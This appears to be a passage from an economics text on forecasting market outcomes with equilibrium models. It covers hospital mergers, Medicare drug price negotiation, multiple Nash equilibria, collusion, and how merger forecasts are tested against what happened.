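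Actual price changes are also difficult to measure. A merger affects bargaining only when the next contract is negotiated, and researchers usually don't know when that is. In the meantime, the buyer may be able to move the acquired hospital onto its own contracts. If the buyer's price is $20,000 and the acquired hospital's was $16,000, the price there rises by 25% at once, even if the two hospitals are too far apart to compete. A forecast based on lost competition would miss this increase, although it might correctly predict the effect of lost competition itself. Garmon's sample also excludes mergers that authorities blocked.

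Two smaller studies give mixed results. Balan and Brand report that Fournier and Gai found that a willingness-to-pay simulation forecast too small a price increase. May and Noether studied two mergers and found that the one with the larger forecast price increase had the smaller actual increase.

Zarek Brot, Zack Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Is There Too Little Antitrust Enforcement in the US Hospital Sector?*, examined more than 1,000 American hospital mergers between 2002 and 2020. The FTC acted against 13 of them, but they found that its standard screening tools would have flagged about a fifth as likely to reduce competition. Among mergers between 2010 and 2015, those the tools would have flagged raised prices by more than 5% on average. This supports using the tools to choose which mergers to investigate, but the average is only weak evidence of how accurate the forecast for a single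 merger would be.

The increase is much smaller than those in older studies. Garmon quotes a 2006 review by William Vogt and Robert Town, which found that mergers of neighbouring hospitals consistently raised prices by 40% or more. The two figures cover different groups of mergers, since a merger can be flagged as worrying even if the hospitals aren't neighbours. Still, an analyst who assumed that a questionable merger normally raises prices by 40% would have greatly overestimated the increases after 2010.

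### Medicare as a buyer of medicines

Governments also bargain over health-care prices, and they can set some of the rules for that bargaining. Medicare, the American public insurance program for older and disabled people, could not negotiate drug prices until a 2022 law required it to negotiate them for certain expensive medicines without generic competition. The negotiated prices for the first ten drugs took effect on January 1, 2026.

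A company can refuse to take part, but it must then pay a heavy tax on the drug's sales or withdraw all its drugs from Medicare and from Medicaid, the program for people on low incomes. This threat can lower the price even if no company refuses. Suppose a treatment costs 10 to produce and is worth 100 more to Medicare than going without it. With equal bargaining weights and no penalty, the two sides would split the gain of 90 and agree on a price of 55. If refusing would cost the company 50 per treatment, the price would be 30.

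The law also sets a ceiling on each price. In the example, a ceiling of 40 would not affect a price of 30, but a ceiling of 25 would lower it to 25. *CMS Obtains Meaningful Discounts for IPAY 2027 Selected Drugs*, an analysis by the law firm Manatt, estimates that the prices agreed in the second round were on average about 28% below the ceilings. An analyst who used the ceilings as forecasts would therefore have predicted prices that were, on average, much too high.

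The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, negotiates drug prices by a method that has something in common with a Nash bargain, although it does not begin by estimating one. According to KFF's *Key Facts About Medicare Drug Price Negotiation* (2026), CMS starts from the price of alternative treatments, which is a reasonable measure of what Medicare would have to pay without the drug. It then adjusts its offer for the drug's clinical benefits and for information about the company, including research costs and how much of them the company has recovered.

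The third round ended in November 2026 with prices for 13 drugs. According to CMS's *Medicare Drug Price Negotiation Program*, the agency raised its offer for every drug, and every company lowered its demand. They agreed on nine prices this way, five of them when the agency accepted the company's figure. For the other four drugs, the company accepted the agency's final written offer.

Rubinstein's model always allows another round of offers, but here the agency makes the final offer. Backward induction implies that a buyer interested only in a low price would wait until the end and then offer the least the company would accept. With the penalty in the example, that would be less than the cost of production. The agency did not do this, which makes sense if it also wants to preserve the incentive to develop drugs, as the law's list of factors suggests. A model in which Medicare has the aims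 of a private insurer would probably forecast prices that are too low.

Before the first negotiations, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) forecast that net prices of the selected drugs would fall by roughly 50% on average, as Pink Sheet's *Medicare Price Negotiation Will Disrupt Rebating In Part D* reported. The table shows the agency's estimates of how much Medicare would have saved if the new prices had applied in an earlier year.

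| Prices in force from | Drugs | Net savings | Year used for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 10 | 22% ($6 billion) | 2023 |
| January 2027 | 15 | 44% ($12 billion) | 2024 |
| January 2028 | 13 | 45% ($9.2 billion) | 2025 |

Savings in the first round fell far short of the forecast average, and those in the next two came close to it. Together, the three rounds saved about 36%. These savings are measured after existing rebates, so they are more informative than discounts from gross prices. A month of the diabetes drug Trulicity, for example, will cost $150 instead of a gross price of $965, but Medicare was already paying less than $965 after rebates.

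Even the net figures may overstate the savings. A separate program requires drug companies to give certain discounts but exempts drugs with negotiated prices. Once CMS accounts for those discounts, the saving in the third round drops from 45% to 33%. *Spending Impact of the First 10 Drugs Selected* raises the same problem about earlier estimates of the first round, and adds that they ignored new competition from generic drugs, which would have lowered prices anyway. According to *Projected Medicare Drug Price Negotiation Savings in 2027*, three of the first ten drugs will have left the program by 2027 because of such competition. Measuring the effect of negotiation therefore also requires a forecast of what prices would have been without it.

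Total drug spending can't settle the matter either because, as CBO notes, the 2022 law also introduced rebates for price increases above inflation and redesigned Medicare's drug benefit, both of which also affect spending.

An analyst forecasting the next round could try to infer Medicare's bargaining weight from the first three, much as hospital analysts learn from past contracts. Savings doubled between the first and second rounds, possibly because Medicare bargained harder. CMS (2025) credited the Trump administration's push for lower prices, but the second round also covered different drugs, which may have had smaller rebates to begin with. The inferred weight would also depend on how much each company thought it would lose by refusing. Since every company in the third round reached an agreement, the results can't be used to tell how close any of them came to refusing.

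## Solving the model, and what to do with several equilibria

A few lines of algebra are enough to find the equilibrium of the two-firm example. A model of a national electricity market may have hundreds of plants and a different price every hour, so an analyst needs a computer to solve it. Many programs stop at the first equilibrium they find, even if the model has others.

### Computing an equilibrium

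The simplest method is to calculate the firms' best responses in turn, following the reactions Cournot described. In the example market, the outputs go from 33.3 to 22.2, 25.9 and 24.7, and are within 0.001 of the equilibrium of 25 after ten steps. This works because each firm changes its output by only a third of a unit when its rival's output changes by one unit. If both firms responded by more than one unit, the steps would grow and lead away from the equilibrium.

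With more firms, the order of the steps matters too. In the four-firm market that started from 20 units each, the price swung forever because all the firms responded at once. If the computer instead updates one firm at a time, using the others' latest outputs, the first round gives 13.3, 15.6, 17.0 and 18.0 units. After the second round, all four firms are within about half a unit of the equilibrium of 16.7 units.

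Lin, Wang and You (2021) used this one-at-a-time method in *Mechanism Design for Efficient Nash Equilibrium in Oligopolistic Markets* for a model of firms bidding to supply a market such as electricity. The method converged in their numerical tests, but they had not yet proved that it always would.

An analyst can also solve all the firms' conditions at once. In the two-firm example, the conditions are 3 × q1 + q2 = 100 and q1 + 3 × q2 = 100, and both hold only when each firm produces 25 units. In most real models the conditions are curves. Newton's method replaces each curve with a straight line at the current guess, solves the resulting linear equations, and uses the solution as the next guess. It is usually fast, but its answer can depend on the first guess. The conditions guarantee only that no firm gains from a small change, so the analyst still has to check large ones, such as closing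 a plant.

Capacity limits need a different kind of condition. Suppose firm 1 can make at most 20 units, and write m for the profit it would gain from one more:

m = 100 − 3 × q1 − q2

Either the plant has room to spare and m is zero, or the plant is full and m is zero or more. Economists call this a complementarity condition and write it as:

m ≥ 0, 20 − q1 ≥ 0, and m × (20 − q1) = 0

Here firm 1's plant is full, firm 2 makes 26.7 units, and the price is 53.3. Firm 1 would pay roughly m, which is 13.3, for room to make one more unit. With 30 plants, there are over a billion combinations of full and partly used plants, so analysts use software that can find a solution to all the conditions without trying every combination.

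Some games reduce to a single optimization problem. In the example market, the equilibrium outputs maximize total surplus minus half the sum of the firms' squared outputs. This works because each firm's condition for maximizing its own profit is also one of the conditions for this maximum, even though no firm is pursuing it. The analyst can therefore use ordinary optimization software and easily add capacity limits.

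Lin and colleagues describe a similar shortcut for markets where demand is fixed and each firm chooses the slope of its supply schedule. With at least three firms, there is only one equilibrium, and the analyst can find it by inflating each firm's cost and then working out the cheapest way to meet demand. For a firm that supplies a quarter of demand, the inflated marginal cost is 1.5 times the real one. With only two firms, each would want to offer less than the other, so no equilibrium exists.

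### When there is exactly one equilibrium

In *Existence and Uniqueness of Equilibrium Points for Concave N-Person Games*, Rosen (1965) gave conditions that many market models meet. An equilibrium exists if each firm can choose any amount within fixed limits, profits never jump when a choice changes slightly, and each further unit adds no more to a firm's profit than the one before.

These conditions allow several equilibria. To rule that out, Rosen used a stricter condition, which roughly requires a firm's incentive to expand to depend more on its own output than on its rivals' outputs. In the two-firm example, the profit from one more unit falls by 3 for each unit the firm already makes and by 1 for each unit its rival makes, so the equilibrium is unique. Rosen also showed that, under this condition, firms that keep adjusting their output in whatever direction raises their own profit will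 reach the equilibrium from any starting point.

Economies of scale can violate the stricter condition. If marginal cost in the example instead starts at 80 and falls by 1.5 with each unit a firm makes, up to about 50 units, a firm's best response is 40 minus twice its rival's output, or nothing if that is negative. There are now three equilibria. In one, each firm makes 13.3 units and the price is 73.3. In the other two, one firm makes 40 units, the other makes nothing, and the price is 60.

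The equilibrium with two active firms is unstable. If one firm makes 14 units instead of 13.3, the firms' alternating best responses are 12, 16, 8, 24, 0 and 40, so the firm that started slightly larger ends up with the whole market.

Steps in capacity can have a similar effect. If each plant in the original example can run only at 20 or 30 units, the equilibrium of 25 each is no longer possible. In each of the two new equilibria, one firm makes 30 units and the other makes 20. The price is 50 in both, but the firm that makes 30 earns 1,050 and the other earns 800.

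With start-up costs, a firm loses money at low output and profits only at higher output. If starting a plant costs 1,200, Newton's method will still return 25 units for each firm, because the start-up cost does not affect the choice between 25 and 26 units. But each firm would then lose 262.5 and do better to stay closed.

Sometimes the only equilibrium is one in which firms choose at random. In the discussion of capacity, two firms with no production costs and capacity for 25 units each charged 50, while two with capacity for 100 each undercut each other down to cost. With capacity for 60 each, neither outcome is an equilibrium. Both firms want to undercut any positive price, but if both charge nothing, one can raise its price to 20, sell 20 units to buyers the other cannot serve, and earn 400. The only equilibrium is for both to pick prices at random between 6.7 and 20.

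All-or-nothing decisions can cause the same problem. Kline and Tamer (2024), in *Counterfactual Analysis in Empirical Games*, describe markets in which each of an odd number of firms wants to enter if and only if the next one stays out. With three firms, A's decision depends on B's, B's on C's, and C's on A's. If A enters, B must be out, so C must be in, but C enters only if A stays out. If A stays out, C enters, so B stays out, and A would then want to enter.

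### A drug company and an insurer

*Who Pays, Who Benefits?* (Coculescu, Janisch and Lehéricy, 2025) models a company with a patent on a life-saving drug and an insurer that covers the drug's full price. People decide whether to buy insurance before they know if they will fall ill. Uninsured people who fall ill then decide whether to pay for the drug themselves. People differ in how likely they think they are to need the drug and in how much they would pay for it.

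If the company and the insurer set their prices at the same time, there is no equilibrium in which anyone buys insurance. Once the premium is fixed, a higher drug price costs insured people nothing and makes insurance more attractive to everyone else, so the company can always gain by raising its price further.

If the company moves first and the insurer can respond, Coculescu and colleagues show that an equilibrium exists under two fairly weak conditions: people's characteristics vary smoothly across the population, and the average amount they would pay is finite. Without smooth variation, an equilibrium may not exist even in a very simple market. If all patients would buy at any price below 100 but not at 100, then 99.9 is better for the company than 99, 99.99 is better still, and no price is best. This problem comes from the assumptions and disappears if patients also buy at exactly 100.

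Having several equilibria is a more serious problem, and Coculescu and colleagues regard it as the normal case in their model. Suppose everyone would pay 100 for the drug and believes they have a 20% chance of needing it, when the real chance is 10%. People will pay a premium of up to 20, so the insurer can afford a drug price of up to 200. Without insurance, the drug company could charge only 100. If the insurer threatens to stop covering the drug at any price above 150, the drug company does best to charge 150. The same is true of any other limit between 100 and 200, so every price in that range can be a Nash equilibrium.

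Backward induction removes most of these equilibria, because an insurer faced with a price of 180 would still profit from covering the drug. The company therefore ignores the insurer's threat to refuse coverage and charges about 200. But if the insurer can commit to its threat, it will choose a limit just above 100. An analyst would need to find out whether the insurer can refuse coverage, for example by checking whether the law requires it to cover the drug.

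Coculescu and colleagues also computed both kinds of equilibrium for several invented populations. When the insurer dictated the drug price, the price was 22% higher in one population and 8% lower in another. An insurer may want a high drug price because it leads more people to buy insurance.

### Which firm enters the market

In the original example market, a firm operating alone makes 33.3 units and earns 1,667, while each of two firms earns 937.5. If entering costs 1,200, a single entrant gains 467, but two entrants would each lose 262.5. There is one equilibrium in which only firm 1 enters and another in which only firm 2 does. The price is 66.7 in both, but the model does not predict which firm will enter.

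In a third equilibrium, each firm enters with 64% probability, which makes the other indifferent between entering and staying out. Both firms enter 41% of the time and neither enters 13% of the time, so an analyst who allows for random choices can no longer be sure even of how many firms will enter.

In *Entry and Competition in Concentrated Markets*, Bresnahan and Reiss (1991) avoided having to predict which firms enter by modeling only how many firms a market can support. They counted the doctors, dentists, druggists, plumbers and other sellers in each of 202 isolated American towns. From these counts they estimated how many residents a town needs to support one firm, two firms and so on.

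An analyst can use these population thresholds to infer how strongly firms compete, even without data on prices. If one dentist needs 2,000 residents and four dentists need 8,000, the extra dentists have not reduced the profit each earns per resident. If four need 16,000, each earns only about half as much per resident, provided their fixed costs are the same. Bresnahan and Reiss found that nearly all the change in competition came with the second or third firm. Prices in one of the industries they studied followed the same pattern, although they leveled off above the price in a competitive city market.

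The number of firms that enter is enough to forecast the price only if the firms are similar. Suppose firm 2's marginal cost is twice firm 1's at every output. Firm 2 would still gain 50 by entering alone, and the market still cannot support both firms, but the price is now 66.7 if firm 1 enters and 75 if firm 2 does. If we knew which firm could decide first, we could forecast the price, because that firm would enter and the other would stay out.

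### Collusion in a repeated market

Two firms that compete in the same market every month can reward and punish each other. In the example, each firm earns 1,000 a month if both hold output at 20 units, and 1,067 in a month when it alone cheats. Suppose both firms make 20 units until either cheats, and 25 forever after that. A firm that cheats earns only 937.5 in every later month.

Whether cheating pays depends on the discount factor, the value today of 1 earned next month. Calling it d, collusion can last if:

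1,000/(1 − d) ≥ 1,067 + 937.5 × d/(1 − d)

This holds if d is at least about 0.52. At an interest rate of 10% a year, the monthly discount factor is about 0.99, so the condition is easy to meet unless the market is likely to close soon or cheating takes years to detect. A known closing date would undo the arrangement, because neither firm would hold back in the final month. Each would then have no reason to hold back in the month before, and so on back to the first month.

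If collusion at 20 units can last, so can many other arrangements. For example, an arrangement in which each firm makes 22 units requires a discount factor of only 0.31 and gives a price of 56. Every price from 50 to 60 is then an equilibrium price, and harsher punishments could also support prices below 50.

The minimum discount factor is therefore a poor guide to whether firms will collude. It rises only from 0.52 with two firms to 0.57 with four, although four-firm laboratory markets were never collusive. *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty* (2021) examines an approach that instead compares the risk and reward of attempting collusion when a firm is unsure whether the others will go along.

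The table applies this idea to the example market. Its last column shows how likely each rival must be to attempt collusion for a firm to gain by attempting it too, if the discount factor is 0.9. The calculation assumes that rivals decide independently, that those who don't attempt collusion produce the equilibrium output, and that a single failure ends collusion permanently.

| Firms | Equilibrium price | Price with full collusion | Minimum discount factor | Confidence needed in each rival |
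|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 60 | 0.52 | 7% |
| 3 | 40 | 57.1 | 0.54 | 25% |
| 4 | 33.3 | 55.6 | 0.57 | 41% |

The confidence needed rises much faster than the minimum discount factor, and this faster rise fits the laboratory results better. But a merger often changes more than the number of firms, and *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty* points out that these other changes can push behavior in the opposite direction.

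### What to report

The most cautious option is to report every equilibrium. This works well if what the reader needs to know is the same in all of them, as the price is when two identical firms could enter. In the repeated market, it means reporting every price from 50 to 60, which does not help a regulator much in deciding whether to investigate the firms.

Bounds give only the lowest and highest values. They are easier to use, but they don't show which outcomes occur together or whether the values between them are possible. In the entry example with unequal costs, a price of 70 lies within the bounds of 66.7 and 75, although neither firm would charge it.

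Kline and Tamer modeled American air routes in late 2023, treating low-cost airlines as one player and all other airlines as another. For small and mid-sized markets, they calculated bounds of 6.2% and 25.9% on the share of routes with no service. The actual share was 16.1%. The range is wide partly because the data do not determine the airlines' profits exactly, so knowing which equilibrium occurs would not remove all the uncertainty.

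Even bounds this wide can sometimes show whether a change would raise or lower the share of routes with no service. Without the other airlines, the share would be between 23.6% and 64.0%, which is above the actual share even at the lower end. Without the low-cost airlines, it would be between 9.3% and 34.7%, so it could rise or fall. Making entry more profitable for the other airlines would reduce it to between 1.4% and 12.1%. Doing the same for the low-cost airlines would put it between 3.0% and 17.4%, which again could be a rise or a fall.

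An analyst who needs a single number can state a rule for choosing among equilibria. One such rule is to look first for an equilibrium that every player prefers to the other equilibria, then for the one that is safest for players who are unsure what the other players will do. *General Social Agents* (2025) applied a rule of this kind to 1,500 games. The first criterion decided 328 games and the second decided 1,026. The paper also notes that economists have not agreed on one best rule.

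If an analyst uses a rule to choose among equilibria, the forecast is only as reliable as that rule. Choosing the equilibrium that all the firms prefer would imply that every group of patient firms colludes, including the four-firm groups that didn't collude in the laboratory. In the entry example, that rule gives no answer because each firm prefers the equilibrium in which it enters. An analyst might instead assume that the firm with lower costs enters, but the other firm may already be in the market.

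Analysts can also estimate from past data which equilibrium firms tend to play. But *Robust Network Targeting with Multiple Nash Equilibria* (2024) warns that a policy change may alter this tendency. The MillerCoors joint venture may be an example, if brewers competed independently before it and followed a price leader afterwards.

Pakes suggests that a realistic model of how firms react to changes could show which equilibrium is more likely. In the market with economies of scale, whichever firm starts out larger takes over if firms play best responses. A learning model can therefore give a precise forecast, but the analyst has to know where the firms start and how they learn, and a new market may have no data on either.

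### When the software finds only one

An analyst who doesn't look for other equilibria bases the forecast on whichever one the software finds. In the market with economies of scale, Newton's method returns 13.3 units for each firm if it starts with equal outputs and treats both firms as active. The analyst would then forecast that a merger lowers the price from 73.3 to 60, because a single owner would produce everything at one plant. But in both stable equilibria one firm already has the whole market, so the merger leaves the price at 60.

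Blevins and Jeong (2026), in *Multiplicity and Uniqueness of Equilibria in Continuous-Time Dynamic Discrete Games*, studied how often multiple equilibria arise in a model where two firms can enter and leave a market over time. They searched 100 million combinations of profits, costs and other settings and found more than one equilibrium in only 3.3% of them. The share reached 16% where the market could not profitably support both firms, the firms had ordinary discount rates, and they could revise their decisions reasonably often. A forecaster would particularly want to know which firm will survive in such markets.

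Nearly all the cases with several equilibria had three. In each of the two stable equilibria, one firm was more likely to be active than the other, and in the third, which was unstable, both firms were equally likely to be active. Blevins and Jeong then generated 500 sets of data from a stable equilibrium and estimated the model with a standard method whose solver started from equal values for both firms. The solver returned the unstable equilibrium every time. The method's estimate of the profit of a firm with no rival averaged about 1.1, when the true value was 2. A method that started from the firms' observed behavior found the right equilibrium almost every time.

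They also simulated a subsidy for entry. In most cases, the stable equilibria gave the same forecast of how often the market would have two firms. But their forecasts of how much of the time a particular firm would be active typically differed by about 80 percentage points. A government could therefore rely on such a forecast if it wants the market served, but not if it is trying to help a particular firm. The agreement about the number of firms depends on the two firms being identical.

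An analyst can look for other equilibria by running the solver from many starting points, including ones that differ across firms, and checking whether small changes to each solution lead away from it. This search may still miss some equilibria. *Complexity Results about Nash Equilibria* shows that counting them is computationally hard, even for games with two identical players. According to Blevins and Jeong, earlier work found that some models of price competition over time can have hundreds of millions of equilibria.

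An analyst who can prove that a model has only one equilibrium does not need to search for others. Blevins and Jeong give conditions for uniqueness that an analyst can check from a model's profits, costs and discount rate. They took settings that had several equilibria and added a subsidy that let firms recover their full entry cost on leaving. With the subsidy, the conditions guaranteed a single equilibrium in 61% of cases, and a numerical search found only one in 78%. A model that fails the conditions may therefore still have a unique equilibrium, but the analyst has to search for others before relying on it.

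## Testing a forecast against what happened

An equilibrium forecast can come close to the actual price for the wrong reasons, and a good model can score badly because of the cases the tester chose. The result also depends on when the forecast was made, what the tester compares it with and which measure of error the tester uses.

### Setting up a fair test

A forecast should be settled before anyone knows the outcome. Björnerstedt and Verboven did this for the Swedish painkiller merger, but most researchers reconstruct a forecast from pre-merger data years after a merger. By then they usually know what happened and may be tempted to adjust the model until it matches. Making several forecasts in advance creates a similar problem, because one of them may be right by luck. The Swedish authority received four, and the 34% forecast deserves credit mainly because the companies' costs gave Björnerstedt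 and Verboven a reason to prefer it that did not depend on the outcome.

The next step is to choose a simpler forecast for comparison, such as no change in price, a price equal to marginal cost, or a rule based on concentration. In Sweden, a forecast of no change would have missed by 42 percentage points, while the simulation missed by 8. For breakfast syrup, a forecast of no change would have been more accurate than the simulations. Comparison with a poor forecast makes any model look good, as comparison with a price of zero did for the models of California's electricity market.

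The tester should measure the error that matters for the decision. Suppose an authority blocks every merger with a forecast price increase above 5%. If the forecast is 20% and the actual increase would be 10%, the forecast is off by 10 points, but the authority is still right to block the merger. If the forecast is 4% and the actual increase would be 6%, the forecast is off by only 2 points, but the authority allows a merger it should have blocked. This authority should count the harmful mergers it would allow and the harmless ones it would block. A health service that has to budget for next year's medicines would care more about the average error.

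When a forecast misses, an analyst can look for the cause by replacing its assumptions with the true values one at a time. Suppose the forecast price for the two merged brands was 55, but the owner charges 60. The analyst learns that demand for each brand has grown by 6 units at every price, and correcting for this raises the forecast to 58. A rise in marginal cost from 10 to 14 would explain the remaining 2. If the company's accounts show that the cost is still 10, the model must be wrong about the shape of demand or about how the owner sets prices.

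Errors in a forecast can also cancel out. *Bridging Quasi-Experimental and Structural Approaches for Robust Evaluation of US Airline Mergers* (Aryal, Chattopadhyaya and Ciliberto, 2025) estimates that Southwest's purchase of AirTran in 2011 raised marginal cost by $27 to $38 per ticket, but also that competition became tougher on the affected routes. Fares rose by only about $10, and part of that increase may reflect baggage fees, which AirTran charged separately and Southwest included in the fare. A forecaster who expected neither the higher costs nor the tougher competition could still have predicted the fare fairly closely.

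The forecaster should report how uncertain the forecast is, including uncertainty from the choice of model as well as statistical error in the demand estimates. *Consequences of Model Choice in Predicting Horizontal Merger Effects* (Panhans and Taragin, 2022) compares Bertrand pricing, a type of auction and Nash bargaining, and finds that the forecast effect of a merger varies with the model. *A Daubert Discipline for Merger Simulation* (Werden, Froeb and Scheffman, 2004) proposes a standard based on the one that American courts apply to expert testimony. An analyst would have to justify each modeling choice likely to matter, or show how much the forecast changes under a different choice.

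Ranges can be tested too, but only over many forecasts. If a forecaster gives a 90% range for each of 100 mergers, about 90 of the outcomes should fall within their ranges. Each outcome is itself an estimate, because nobody observes what the price would have been without the merger. When Aryal and colleagues applied the conventional method to their four airline mergers, some fares seemed to fall. They found no reductions when they used changes in fares instead of levels, to allow for fares moving slowly.

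### Old data and new changes

A model can be tested in three ways, which differ greatly in difficulty. The easiest test is to tune the model to past data and check how well it fits the same data. The German electricity models, with 40 versions of each to choose from, passed this test. A harder test is to predict data that the analyst set aside while building the model. The hardest is to predict the effect of a change that has not happened before, and only this test matches what someone deciding on a merger or a new market rule has to do.

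The example market shows why success with held-back data may not be enough. Suppose an analyst sees that the two firms make 25 units each at a price of 50, but doesn't know their costs. The usual explanation, that marginal cost is q and the firms play the Cournot equilibrium, fits these figures exactly. So does the explanation that marginal cost is 2q and the firms take the price as given.

Suppose the analyst tests the two models on data from a cold month, when demand is 130 minus the price. Both predict 32.5 units per firm and a price of 65. They also agree in every other month if demand only shifts up or down, so testing them on years of held-back data would not show which is right. But if one owner buys both plants and uses its full market power when demand is 100 minus the price, the price will be 60 under the first model and 66.7 under the second.

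The gap in accuracy between models can grow when conditions change. Chiang and colleagues built a neural network for air fares. On the data used to build it, its squared error was about 40% smaller than the Bertrand model's. After American Airlines and US Airways merged, its error was more than 80% smaller. An analyst who looked only at the fit to old data would have underestimated the network's advantage in this case, and might overestimate it in another.

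### Testing how firms compete

Analysts can sometimes tell models of conduct apart before a merger by studying how firms respond when buyers become more or less sensitive to price, as the economist Timothy Bresnahan proposed. Suppose buyers in the example market still want 50 units at a price of 50, but each change of 1 in the price now changes their purchases by 2 units instead of 1. Price-takers would keep making 25 units each at a price of 50. For Cournot firms, an extra unit would now lower the price by only half as much, so they would expand to 30 units each, and the price would fall to 45.

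Modern tests use the same idea for differentiated products. Suppose the two brands from the earlier example are secretly colluding in two towns. Marginal cost is 10 in both towns, but in one of them tourists add 30 units to demand for each brand. The analyst uses observed prices and sales, along with estimated demand, to work out what marginal cost would have to be under each assumption about conduct.

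| | Ordinary town | Tourist town |
|---|---|---|
| Price | 55 | 70 |
| Sales per brand | 45 | 60 |
| Implied cost if the firms price independently | 32.5 | 40 |
| Implied cost if the firms collude | 10 | 10 |

A cost of 32.5 looked normal in the ordinary town alone. But tourists should not make the product more expensive to produce, so the jump to 40 counts against independent pricing, provided that marginal cost stays the same as output grows.

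Real towns also differ in costs that the analyst can't see, so a test needs many markets and a way to allow for chance. Backus, Conlon and Sinkinson (2021), in *Common Ownership and Competition in the Ready-To-Eat Cereal Industry*, set out a procedure for comparing two models:

1. For each model, subtract the implied markup from the price to get the implied cost, and remove the part that known cost factors, such as ingredient prices, can explain.
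2. Find facts that affect markups but not costs, such as which rival products are on sale, and use them to predict where the two models' markups will differ most.
3. For each model, measure how closely the unexplained part of cost moves with that predicted difference. Under the right model, the two should be unrelated.
4. Repeat the calculation on many random resamples of the data to see how much the results vary by chance.
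5. Prefer the model with the weaker relationship if the gap between the models is about twice its standard error or more. Otherwise, conclude that the data cannot separate them.

Backus and colleagues used the test to check whether cereal makers compete less because the same investment funds own shares in several of them. If managers served those shareholders' whole portfolios, each firm would give some weight to its rivals' profits. The test clearly favored the model in which each firm maximizes only its own profit. It also rejected versions in which managers act on 30% or more of the shareholders' interest in rivals. At smaller percentages, the markups are too similar for the test to distinguish the models.

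This procedure tests which of two models fits better, not whether either is true. *Testing Firm Conduct* (Duarte, Magnolfi and colleagues, 2023) likens this difference to that between "preponderance of the evidence" and proof beyond reasonable doubt. If the analyst has made even a small mistake about demand, a test of whether a model is exactly right will reject every model, given enough data. A relative test can still pick the model closer to the truth, but if both models are bad, the better one may still forecast poorly.

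Relative tests also need facts that noticeably affect markups. If a chain charges the same price in every town, a local change in a rival's costs will barely affect that price, so the test can't show how the firms compete. Duarte and colleagues developed a check for this problem and applied it to five models of how yogurt makers and shops set prices. Several commonly used sets of facts were too weak to tell the models apart. All the strong ones supported a model in which the manufacturers set the retail price.

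The best evidence to use depends on the policy question. In *Learning Firm Conduct*, Dearing, Magnolfi and colleagues (2024) show that changes in rivals' costs, in products and in taxes each reveal different aspects of conduct. Suppose shops charge exactly their cost in one model and twice their cost in another. A change in a rival's cost cannot distinguish the models, because shops don't react to rivals in either one. But a tax of 1 per unit would raise the price by 1 in the first model and by 2 in the second.

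To study the best tax on cannabis in Washington State, Dearing and colleagues used tax changes to compare Bertrand pricing with the rule of charging twice the cost. The rule fit the data from 2014 to 2017 better. It implied that a tax of 38% would raise the most revenue, close to the actual rate of 37%. Legal cannabis shops were new at the time, so the rule's better fit is consistent with evidence from other young markets that firms take a while to reach an equilibrium.

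A more recent test needs fewer assumptions about demand. When setting a price, a firm acting independently should consider the other products it owns, while a cartel member should also consider its partners' products. *A Price-Regression Test of Collusive Conduct* (2025) compares how well each set of products explains prices. The analyst has to name the suspected partners, so the test could help an authority that already suspects particular firms.

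None of these tests can rule out that firms will start to compete differently after a merger, as American brewers apparently did after the MillerCoors joint venture.

### The mergers that researchers can study

A merger can test a forecast only if it goes ahead. Authorities block some of the deals they expect to be most harmful, and firms never propose others because they expect a challenge. As in the consumer-goods study, this can make a sound model's forecasts look too high.

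Blocking mergers with high forecasts can also make a useful forecast look uninformative. Suppose the forecast price changes for all proposed mergers are spread evenly between 0% and 20%, and each actual change is randomly 5 percentage points above or below its forecast. The forecasts then explain 57% of the variation in price changes. If the authority blocks every merger with a forecast above 5%, the forecasts explain only 8% of the variation among the rest, although their errors are the same size as before.

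A small average price increase among completed mergers does not show that an authority is strict. Bhattacharya and colleagues cite Dennis Carlton's argument that strictness depends on the most harmful merger the authority would knowingly allow. The authority's forecasts are uncertain, so it will mistakenly allow some harmful mergers and block some harmless ones. Estimates of the largest expected price increase that American agencies would allow are also uncertain. In one version of their study it is 8% to 9%, and in another it is about 4% to 8%.

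Researchers' choice of cases adds to the problem. Bhattacharya and colleagues avoided this by including every large deal in their consumer-goods data, although they still could not observe the blocked ones. Ashenfelter and Hosken (2008), in *The Effect of Mergers on Consumer Prices*, chose five completed mergers that seemed to have worried the authorities most. Four raised some prices. If these were the most worrying mergers, the results give an upper limit on the typical effect of completed mergers.

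Another option is to study a period of weak enforcement, as Garmon did with hospital mergers from the late 1990s. More of the harmful mergers went ahead then, but hospitals have changed so much since then that the results may no longer apply. Garmon therefore added more recent mergers, which brought back some of the selection bias.

A completed merger usually changes more than who owns the firms. Garmon notes that hospitals often get new managers and different costs at the same time. In consumer goods, Bhattacharya and colleagues found that the merging firms' sales fell by about 7% on average, and that these declines often coincided with fewer products and fewer shops stocking them. A simulation that assumes the same products stay on the shelves would miss this. In an earlier version of the large test of merger simulations, listed in the American Economic Association's *Testing Conduct* (2026)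 session, Bhattacharya and colleagues used the forecast errors to estimate what had changed after 92 mergers. They found signs of both cost savings and firms no longer competing as the Bertrand model assumes.

### Models or past cases

Some economists would rather forecast a merger's effect from what happened after earlier mergers than from a simulation. Angrist and Pischke (2010), in *The Credibility Revolution in Empirical Economics*, argue that research on industries should rely more on direct measurement of the effects of past changes. A researcher might compare prices in towns where two merging firms competed with prices in towns where they did not. This comparison mainly assumes that prices in both groups would otherwise have moved in parallel, which readers can partly check against earlier years. A simulation depends on many assumptions about demand, costs and conduct, some of which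 are hard to check.

In *Taking the Dogma out of Econometrics* (2010), Nevo and Whinston defend structural models but write that "structural analysis is not a substitute for credible inference" (quoted in The Incidental Economist's *IO vs Labor Economics*). They see structural analysis and credible inference as complements, because a competition authority has to apply what it learned from past cases to a merger that may differ from all of them. Liran Einav and Jonathan Levin made a similar case for models in a 2010 review of the field.

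The merger of the two brands, for example, raised prices by 37.5%. Suppose the next proposed merger involves two brands with the same costs, but only a quarter of the customers who leave one would buy the other, instead of half. An authority that applied the earlier result would predict another 37.5% increase. Solving the model with the new figure gives an increase of about 12%. The authority could do without the model if it had data on many past mergers with different degrees of overlap between the brands, but it seldom has such data.

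Direct comparisons also depend on assumptions about conduct. In the emission allowance example, the same cost increase can raise the price by 7.5 if firms play the Cournot equilibrium and by 10 if they sell at marginal cost. If conduct differs in this way between the towns being compared, a rise in fuel costs of that size will make their prices diverge by 2.5 even if the merger had no effect. Aryal and colleagues make this point in general terms and also show that, in a simple model, the price effect measured by a direct comparison is the change in marginal cost times the share that firms pass on, plus the effect of any change in conduct. A comparison might therefore find no effect because a large cost saving offset an equally large loss of competition, and the next merger might bring only the loss.

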